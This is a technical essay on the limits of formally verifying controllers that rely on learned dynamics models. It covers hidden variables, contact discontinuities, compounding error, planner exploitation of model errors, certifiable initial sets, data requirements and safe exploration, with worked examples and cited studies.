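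Neural networks can also have large errors between samples, even where samples are plentiful. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 uniform samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19. They also prove that the number of samples needed to guarantee a small error everywhere can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. For ReLU networks with 15 input variables and seven layers, their example requires more samples than there are atoms in the universe, whichever learning algorithm the engineer uses. The theorem assumes that the engineer knows only the size of the network that generated the data and a limit on its weights. Real dynamics may be much easier to learn, but to rely on this, the engineer needs evidence of what makes them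 easier.

### Hidden variables

Suppose a robot pushes a cart, and the data don't record whether the cart is loaded. The same push moves the cart by 1 when it is empty and by 0.5 when it is loaded, and each case makes up half the data. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is 0.75, which is wrong by 0.25 every time. More data of the same kind won't correct this error. The data density at this state-action pair is high, and the members of an ensemble will agree on 0.75, so neither density nor ensemble disagreement will reveal the error.

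The error also repeats in the same direction while the load stays the same. After ten pushes, an empty cart is 2.5 ahead of the prediction. Independent errors of 0.25 in either direction would typically add up to about 0.8, so a margin that treats the hidden load as random noise would be too small.

Belkhale, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Flight with Suspended Payloads*, encountered this problem with a real quadcopter carrying a load on a string. Their 16,000 data points covered strings of 18 and 30 centimetres, the same two lengths they tested. The recorded state was the load's position and size in a camera image, which do not reveal the string's length. A model that used only the current state and action failed all 30 trials because the load left the camera's view.

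Giving the model the last eight states and actions solved the problem, with an average tracking error of 32 to 42 pixels. The history also contains information about the load's velocity, which the recorded state lacked, so this result alone does not show that string length was the cause. But adding only an estimate of the string length to the original state reduced the error further, to 26 to 32 pixels.

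### Jumps from contact and friction

A foot moving down at speed 1 stops when it touches the ground, so its next velocity as a function of height jumps from −1 to 0. A network with continuous activation functions cannot reproduce the jump. Its prediction has to pass through −0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 because the true velocity is either −1 or 0. More recordings can narrow the range of heights where this happens, which lowers the average error, but the largest error is always at least half the jump.

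Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, measured the effect by simulating a cube thrown onto ground of three stiffnesses. The stiffer the ground, the more abruptly the cube's velocity changes on impact. Increasing the training data from 50 to 5,000 trajectories reduced the gap between test and training error more than a hundredfold on the two softer grounds, but less than tenfold on the stiffest. Models trained on 5,000 trajectories with the stiffest ground made worse predictions over 50 steps than models trained on 50 trajectories with the softest.

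Stiff impacts are also inherently harder to predict, because a tiny measurement error can change which way the cube tumbles. To allow for this, Parmar and colleagues ran the exact simulator from the same noisy measurements. Its error accounted for only about half of the networks' training error on the stiffest ground. The ten-centimetre cube still sank 12 millimetres into even that ground, so hard floors may cause larger errors.

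Dry friction has a similar jump, because its force reverses as soon as the direction of motion does. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) notes that a finite network with continuous activations can only approximate this jump. The paper adds a friction term proportional to tanh(kv), where v is the velocity and k sets the sharpness. With k = 100, the term reaches 96 per cent of its full strength at a velocity of 0.02. Some error remains, but only in very slow motion.

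### Wear and other changes

A motor that moves the state by a when new might move it by only 0.8a once worn. For a = 0.5, a model trained on recordings of the new motor overestimates the movement by 0.1, which is twice the error bound in the running example. The state-action pair is as close to the recordings as before, so it still passes a coverage check. If engineers add new recordings without removing the old ones, wear becomes a hidden variable and the model learns an average of the new and worn motor's behavior.

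Some models adapt during operation, with varying success. In one example from *ε-WM* (2026), the friction in a robot arm's joints fell by 62 per cent shortly before the prediction began. After 40 steps, the arm position predicted by ReBAL, an adaptive model, was off by 23.7 centimetres on average. The paper's own model was off by 6.5 centimetres.

### Errors that build up

Small errors at each step can become a large error over a trajectory. Let Λ be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. If the one-step error is at most ε, the error after K steps is at most

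ε(1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λᴷ⁻¹)

In the running example, Λ = 1.2 and ε = 0.05, so the bound reaches 1.3 after ten steps. If Λ is below 1, the bound levels off instead.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) derives this bound using the learned model's Λ, which a verifier can calculate from the network's weights. The one-step bound then has to hold at the states the real system visits. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the Λ of the true dynamics instead, so the one-step bound has to hold along the predicted trajectory.

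A verifier that adds ε to every enclosure already allows for this growth, but an engineer who checks one-step predictions and then trusts a long simulation does not. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several ways to limit the growth and concludes that none eliminates it.

### Planners that exploit favourable errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates are correct on average, but the plan with the highest estimate looks about 0.25 better than it is. With 10,000 plans, the expected overestimate rises to about 0.39. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) calls this bias the optimizer's curse. According to *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026), the problem arises whenever a search concentrates on errors that are rare in the data,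 regardless of the search method.

This matters for a fixed controller too. If engineers trained the controller on the model's predictions, it may have learned to steer the system into states where those predictions are too optimistic.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on published models that predict compressed camera images. Their main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. In a task where an agent must go through a door between two rooms, 56 per cent of plans succeeded after 11 rounds but only 39 per cent after 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

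A novelty score, the distance from a plan's predicted final state to the nearest training example, was no better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones. On a second task, moving a cube with a robot arm, 95 per cent of the failed plans had predicted final states as close to the training data as real images were. Only 3 per cent of the actions in that task were outside the recorded range, and limiting actions to that range did not reduce the 16 per cent share of lost solutions. But neither check tests whether every state-action pair along a plan is close to a recording, so a full coverage check might have rejected some of the failed plans.

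The problem was small in six of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, where the final plan failed on at most 8 per cent of the problems solved earlier. Tian and colleagues traced the high rate of these failures in the door task to a fault in the data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss looked normal because the validation data had the same fault. When they trained the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 39 to 82 per cent.

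### Which remedies address which failures

A bound on smoothness rules out large errors confined to very small regions. Aguilar Martín proves that if f and g each change by at most L per unit of distance and differ by η at some point, they must differ by more than ε at every point of the domain closer than

(η − ε) / 2L

With L = 1.2, η = 1 and ε = 0.05, this distance is about 0.4. In the interval [−1, 1], the region of large error would fill at least a fifth of the length, so 1,000 uniform samples would almost certainly hit it. In 16 dimensions, a ball of this radius fills only about a trillionth of the cube [−1, 1]¹⁶, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss it.

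The smoothness bound doesn't apply to the cart's wall, because an instant stop has no finite L. Estimating L can reveal a hidden load, because the load makes the estimate infinite, but noise does too. For contact, *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) bounds the difference between the abrupt dynamics and a smoothed version, and includes that bound in the computed reachable sets. The resulting guarantee covers the abrupt dynamics, but the method starts from known contact equations, which a learned model lacks.

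Testing the model on states the controller reaches addresses selection. Ordinary random tests can miss those states almost entirely. In one of Aguilar Martín's calculations, only 1.9 per cent of the planner's queries to the model fell in the region where the random test provably detects errors as large as the missing wall. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) also retrains the model on trajectories the planner produces.

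New trajectories can also reveal wear and hidden loads, provided they include the conditions the system will face in operation. However, they give only statistical evidence. If 1,000 independent trajectories contain no error above ε, up to about 0.3 per cent of all trajectories could still contain one, at 95 per cent confidence.

Ensembles help where the data allow the networks to make different predictions, but not against errors that every network learns from the data, such as those caused by a wrong position label. In the door task, Tian and colleagues raised the success rate from 39 to 61 per cent by penalising disagreement among five models. With their own check, the success rate was 76 per cent. The check uses a small network to infer the total action in each block of five actions from the predicted states, and penalises plans whose actions do not match the inferred ones. Seo and colleagues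 note that disagreement in their ensemble may not reflect the uncertainty of the model it monitors.

Building physical laws into a model can help with jumps and hidden variables, but only if the engineer includes the right ones. Parmar and colleagues warn about adding a network to correct an imperfect physics model. If the physics model puts a contact in the wrong place, the network has to cancel the false jump and learn the real one.

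### Accuracy outside the data

Coverage is not sufficient for accuracy, and it is not necessary either, because a model with the right structure can be accurate where there are no recordings. Suppose an engineer knows that the closed loop in the running example has the form x⁺ = θx, and fits a model of the same form. If the model's error at x = 1 is at most 0.05, the fitted θ is within 0.05 of the true value, so the error at any x is at most 0.05|x|. At x = 1.1, outside the covered region, the real next state must therefore lie between 1.265 and 1.375. Without knowing the form, the engineer could not rule out a next state of 3.

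In *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a simulated robot arm holding a cube of unknown mass. Their model, PICR, learns the arm's inertia and potential energy and derives the arm's motion from them using the laws of mechanics. To adjust both quantities to the current load, it infers four numbers from the last 12 recorded states and the torques between them. The training loads weighed at most 2 kilograms, but the test load rose to 4. The table compares PICR with four other models by the average distance between points on the predicted and real cubes.

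| Model | Laws of mechanics built in | Infers the current load's effect | Error, 0.1–2 kg | Error, 2–4 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICR | yes | yes | 4.9 cm | 6.8 cm |
| RWM | no | yes | 7.5 cm | 11.2 cm |
| CaDM | no | yes | 6.1 cm | 11.4 cm |
| CaDeLaC | yes | yes | 8.8 cm | 21.4 cm |
| DeLaN | yes | no | 7.0 cm | 25.8 cm |

DeLaN, which cannot detect a change of load, had the largest error on heavy loads even though it has the laws of mechanics built in. CaDeLaC can detect a change of load and also has these laws built in, but it did little better, so combining the two features is not enough by itself. PICR was also trained with the loads' masses and centres of mass as labels, an advantage the other four models did not have.

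*Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll et al., 2026) reports a similar dependence on structure in models that learn from time series. Earlier models struggled to predict behaviour beyond a tipping point, where a system switches to a new kind of motion. Trede and colleagues attribute this to structural assumptions that do not match typical physical systems. After they changed those assumptions, the models predicted behaviour accurately in regimes absent from the training data.

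A verifier could use such a structure to extend the trusted domain beyond the recordings. In the linear example, it could accept x = 1.1 with an error bound of 0.055. The proof would then depend on the dynamics staying linear outside the recorded range. If the machine has a mechanical stop at 1.05, that assumption is false, and no recording between −1 and 1 would reveal the stop.

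## How much less can be proved: initial sets and horizons

An engineer who knows nothing about the structure of the dynamics has to keep every verified trajectory within the recorded data, which reduces the set of initial states that can be verified. The verifier can accept an initial state only if no permitted model error can take the trajectory out of D before the horizon ends. If the closed loop pushes states apart, few initial states may qualify even for a horizon of a handful of steps, but the restriction may not exclude any if the closed loop is contracting.

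### Working backwards from the covered region

Write h(x) = g(x, π(x)) for the learned closed loop, as before, and treat D as a set of states, since π fixes the action at each one. Start with Z₀ = D and repeat

Zₖ₊₁ = { x in D : every point within ε of h(x) lies in Zₖ }

The set Zₖ contains the states from which the system stays covered at every step from 0 to k, whatever errors of up to ε occur. From any other state, some sequence of permitted errors leads out of D, so no proof based only on g, D and ε can include that state. Zₖ is therefore the certifiable initial set for coverage over k steps. If D contains unsafe states, the verifier removes them first.

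A longer horizon never adds initial states. Z₁ is a subset of Z₀ by definition. If Zₖ is a subset of Zₖ₋₁, then any state whose possible successors all lie in Zₖ also has all of them in Zₖ₋₁, so Zₖ₊₁ is a subset of Zₖ. If two successive sets are equal, the recursion has reached an invariant set and the proof holds for every horizon.

In the running example, each Zₖ is an interval [−sₖ, sₖ], with s₀ = 1. Each new half-width has to satisfy 1.2sₖ₊₁ + 0.05 = sₖ, which gives

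sₖ = 1.25/1.2ᵏ − 0.25

The half-width of the initial set is 0.79 for one step, 0.47 for three and 0.04 for eight. No state passes for nine steps, not even 0, because errors of 0.05 at each step can add up to 1.04 if they are all in the same direction.

As before, a safety proof can run one step longer than coverage. From any state within 0.47 of zero, the system can be at most 1.25 from zero after four steps, which is below the unsafe limit of 1.5.

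With x⁺ = 0.8x instead, D is invariant, so every Zₖ equals D and the restriction excludes no initial states. The same holds for any factor up to 0.95. With a factor of 1, the half-width of Zₖ falls by 0.05 per step and reaches zero after 20 steps.

Losses compound across dimensions. If a system has six independent coordinates that each behave like the running example, the one-step set holds 25 per cent of the covered volume, the three-step set about 1.1 per cent, and the eight-step set about five billionths.

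### Four ways to lose an initial state

A verifier may accept even fewer states than Zₖ contains, and some of the states missing from Zₖ may be harmless in the real system. These losses have four causes.

The first is true departure, where the real system itself leaves the data. If the real system follows x⁺ = 1.2x exactly, only trajectories that start within 0.58 of zero stay in D for three steps. Better verification cannot recover the other initial states.

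The second is the margin for model error, which reduces the half-width from 0.58 to 0.47. Starting from states between these two limits, the system would stay within the training data, but the verifier has to allow for model errors that could take it outside.

Loose enclosures can shrink the certifiable initial set much more. Suppose the loop 1.2x comes from a model g(x, a) = 1.5x + a and a controller π(x) = −0.3x. A verifier that treats the state and the action as independent adds the ranges of 1.5x and a, so its enclosures grow by a factor of 1.8 per step instead of 1.2. The table shows the half-width of the initial set that each calculation can certify.

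| Steps | Exact model | Error up to 0.05 | Error up to 0.05, loose enclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | none |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.04 | none |
| 9 | 0.19 | none | none |

The last cause is a representation of D that omits covered states. Storing D as [−0.9, 0.9] reduces the three-step half-width only from 0.47 to 0.42, but a small hole inside D can remove more initial states. Suppose a grid has an empty cell between 0.5 and 0.52. For one step, the verifier has to reject every state between 0.375 and 0.475, since an error could put its successor in the hole. For two steps, it also has to reject the states that could reach this wider gap, and the third step extends the gap again. The certifiable set for three steps is then [−0.47, 0.18], so a hole covering 1 per cent of D removes about 30 per cent of the certifiable initial states.

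### Finding out what blocked a proof

A proof of coverage over three steps can fail for different reasons, depending on the initial set. From [−0.6, 0.6], the model's prediction leaves D even without any error, reaching 1.04. From [−0.5, 0.5], the prediction reaches only 0.86, but the worst errors take it to 1.05, so the proof fails because of the error margin. From [−0.4, 0.4], even the worst errors take it only to 0.87, so if a verifier still fails, its enclosures are too loose.

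An engineer can make the same distinctions for a neural network. If an exact solver finds a departure, it returns the initial state and the errors that caused it. Replaying the trajectory with the errors set to zero shows whether the departure depended on the margin. If the solver proves that no trajectory leaves D but the enclosures do, the enclosures must be too loose. Where exact solving is too slow, the engineer can use optimisation to search for errors that cause a departure, but a failed search only suggests that the enclosures are too loose.

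A departure in the replay does not prove that the real system departs, because the real errors may push the state inwards. In the example, a system that starts at 0.6 could still be in D after three steps, but one that starts beyond 0.68 could not. Runs on the real machine can show whether the system leaves D in the cases in between.

The engineer checks the representation by measuring the distance from the departing pair to the nearest recording. If the pair is close enough for the error bound to apply, D should have included it.

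Experiments by Wu and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of loose enclosures. They assume that the network describes the system exactly and set no limits based on data, so only real failures and loose enclosures can block a proof. One task was a quadrotor moving in two dimensions among moving obstacles. For five of six controllers trained with earlier methods, the verifier could not certify any part of the initial set for 50 steps, although more than 99 per cent of sampled starts were safe for that long. Rare failures may explain part of this gap, since one unsafe start prevents a whole cell of the initial set from being certified, but loose enclosures are more likely to be the main cause.

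### Splitting and tightening

Splitting the initial set partly makes up for loose enclosures. In the example with g(x, a) = 1.5x + a, cutting the initial states into 78 pieces of width 0.01 raises the three-step half-width from 0.12 to 0.39. No amount of splitting at the start can raise it above 0.40, because the verifier adds an interval of possible errors at each step, and its later steps enlarge that interval by a factor of 1.8 too. Splitting the later enclosures as well would remove this excess, but it would require more pieces at every step.

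The number of pieces is the main obstacle. In six dimensions, splitting each axis into 78 pieces produces more than 200 billion pieces in total. Wu and colleagues use fewer pieces by first splitting the variables that appear in the safety constraints, such as a drone's position and angle. They then split the variables for which a small change in width would most reduce the overlap with the unsafe set, and stop at a fixed budget. Coverage checks probably benefit less from this approach, because D usually limits every variable.

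Shen and Chou track the linear relation between state and action, which would recover the full 0.47 here without splitting. But even a perfect enclosure method could not certify more than Zₖ.

### Controllers and models that are easier to verify

An engineer who is free to change the controller can reduce both true departures and looseness. Wu and colleagues start with a controller from ordinary safe reinforcement learning and train it further, first for safety over one step and then over longer horizons. The training loss penalizes enclosures that touch the unsafe set. Cells that came close to failing at a shorter horizon stay in the training set so later training doesn't undo earlier progress.

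Some cells may still fail. Wu and colleagues group them by the constraint they violate, such as a collision with a particular obstacle, and fine-tune a separate controller for each group. In operation, the initial state determines which controller runs. The planar quadrotor tasks needed four controllers with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones.

The table gives the longest horizon that the verifier could certify from the whole initial set, together with the average reward for completing the task.

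| Task | Best of six earlier methods | Trained for verification | Reward, earlier methods | Reward, trained for verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 8 steps | 80 steps | 326–383 | 214 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 13 | 50 | 287–393 | 401 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 14 | 50 | 339–411 | 401 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 8 | 50 | 362–374 | 364 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 4 | 15 | 79–145 | 122 |

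Lane following was the only task in which the new controllers lost a lot of reward. On the 3D quadrotor, which has twelve state variables, the proofs cover only 15 steps, even though every sampled run stayed safe for all 500.

The same penalty could apply to enclosures that leave D. But a more contracting controller often needs stronger actions than the recordings contain, so it may leave D immediately.

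Shen and Chou also train the dynamics model to have small enclosures, by adding a penalty on their size to the prediction loss. When the proof is about a real machine, this can introduce error, because a model can shrink its enclosures by predicting more contraction than the machine has. That error belongs in ε, so the engineer has to establish ε after this training, and a larger ε may cancel the gain from smaller enclosures.

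### What coverage costs in data

Suppose each recording covers a box of half-width 0.1 centered on it. Covering [−1, 1] takes ten such boxes, and covering [−1, 1]ⁿ takes 10ⁿ. A system with two state variables and one action therefore needs a thousand recordings. The quadrotor, with twelve state variables and four actions, needs 10¹⁶, which would take over 300,000 years at a thousand recordings per second. If the engineer records only under the controller to be verified, the states determine the actions, and the count falls to roughly 10¹².

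These counts assume perfectly placed recordings. If the samples are random and one sample is enough to cover a cell, covering all thousand cells in three dimensions takes about 7,500 samples on average.

Knuth and colleagues reduced the number of recordings they needed by flying their quadrotor, which has six states and six controls, only near hover, at angles of at most 9 degrees. Boxes of half-width 0.1 would still require about eight billion recordings there, roughly a thousand times as many as the nine million they used. They needed fewer because they allowed a larger distance to the nearest recording. They also built in the part of the dynamics that carries the old state forward, so the network had to learn only the effect of the controls.

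Where new recordings help most depends on the horizon. In the running example, ε = 0.05 is the largest recorded error, 0.02, plus an allowance for the gaps between recordings. Unlimited recordings inside [−1, 1] could at best reduce ε to 0.02. The engineer could instead extend the recordings to 1.5 on both sides. About five more at the old spacing would be enough if the error bound of 0.05 also holds there.

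| Steps | Original data | Denser data, ε = 0.02 | Wider data, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 10 | none | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 13 | none | 0.003 | none |

Widening the training data helps more over short horizons, because it gives trajectories farther to go before they leave D. Over long horizons, accumulated error dominates, so model accuracy matters more. If the verifier reports which departures blocked a proof, the engineer can first record data near the pairs where they occurred. But when the system is unsafe to operate there, collecting the data is itself a control problem.

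### Enlarging the region safely

Safe exploration collects data beyond the current region while keeping a proven way back. Suppose a backup controller gives x⁺ = 0.8x, and this loop's error also changes by at most 0.3 per unit of distance and is at most 0.02 at the recording at 1. From 0.9, the original controller takes the system to at most 1.13. The backup loop's error there is at most 0.3 × 0.13 + 0.02 = 0.059, so the next state is at most 0.8 × 1.13 + 0.059 = 0.963, which is back in D. The trip produces a recording outside D, which the engineer can use to extend the region and plan a longer trip.

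This calculation assumes that the limit of 0.3 holds beyond 1, where there are no data. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that safe learning of this kind is impossible without further assumptions, because the method must generalise to states it has not visited. They assume continuity with known constants, a well-calibrated statistical model and an initial controller that is safe in a small region.

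Their certified region is the largest level set of a Lyapunov function in which the function's value falls at each step under every plausible version of the dynamics. Among the state-action pairs in this region that keep the next state inside it, the method picks the one with the most uncertain outcome. It then records the result, updates the model and controller, and computes a new region. On a simulated pendulum, 50 data points were enough to visibly enlarge the region, which stayed within the true safe region.

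Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure eventually finds nearly everything that can be certified from its starting region with the given Lyapunov function. The experiment uses a more practical version without that guarantee. This version also replaces the theoretical confidence margin with a fixed multiple of the model's uncertainty, so the stated probability holds for each state separately instead of for all states together. The check runs over a grid of states, so the computation required grows exponentially with dimension.

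The planner can let the system leave the certified region for longer, as long as each plan ends in a known safe set. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, tested return plans of one to five steps on a pendulum. With one step, the system could hardly leave the safe set and soon stopped learning much. Four steps gave the most information. With five, the predicted uncertainty at the end was often too large to fit inside the safe set, so the planner became too cautious. Longer plans gave less information at first but overtook shorter ones as the model improved, which suggests lengthening the plan during exploration.

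In a second task, a cart had to move along a rail while balancing a pole. Between 10 and 88 per cent of runs failed without a return plan, depending on how far ahead the controller planned, and none failed with a two-step return plan. However, Koller and colleagues designed the backup controller from the true equations, which an engineer with only recordings doesn't have.

Most of these studies do not report the size of the certified set as a number. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It starts with a known linear model and learns the remaining dynamics with a Gaussian process. On a system with two state variables, the certified set grew by 27.7 per cent as the training data increased from 100 to 3,400 points. Nearly all of this growth came by 1,000 points. After that, the model's average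 uncertainty fell by more than half, but the set grew by less than 3 per cent. A shortage of this kind of data was evidently no longer the main limit. Tonini and colleagues name their worst-case bound on each step as one reason the method is cautious.

The early certificates were also less reliable than they seemed. In the first three rounds, the model's 95 per cent intervals contained only 37 per cent of the test values. The safety margin was about 1.3 times as wide as those intervals, which was probably still too narrow. No run broke a constraint, but with such a poorly calibrated model this is weak evidence that the certificate was sound. The definition of the set raises another doubt. It includes every state where some action makes the energy fall, but falling energy only guarantees that the system stays inside a level set. The condition therefore has to hold throughout that level set,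 as Berkenkamp and colleagues require.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, by Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), avoids two assumptions common in exploration methods: that engineers can reset the system between trials, and that the system can reach the exact state where they want a measurement. Each plan has to be safe and return to a known safe set under every plausible version of the dynamics. Under at least one version, it also has to visit a pair where the model is uncertain. The real system then either follows that version closely enough to provide a useful measurement at an uncertain pair, or deviates from it, which shows that the model was wrong somewhere along the way.

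Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this exploration stays safe and finishes after a finite number of rounds. The system can then use any policy that is safe by a chosen margin and connected to the policies it started with. It cannot discover a safe policy if every gradual change from the known policies to that one passes through unsafe policies. The margin cannot be arbitrarily small when the system is noisy.

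Even this guarantee can require a great deal of data. Prajapat and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm needs to get within t of the best performance. For a common class of moderately smooth dynamics, it grows in proportion to

t^−(2 + n/ν)

where n is the number of state variables and ν measures smoothness. With ν = 2.5, halving t multiplies the bound by about 21 for six state variables and by about 111 for twelve. For very smooth dynamics the growth is much slower. The horizon matters as well. In their analysis, the dependence on horizon is exponential if the closed loop can push states apart, like the factor 1.2 in the running example, and polynomial if it contracts.
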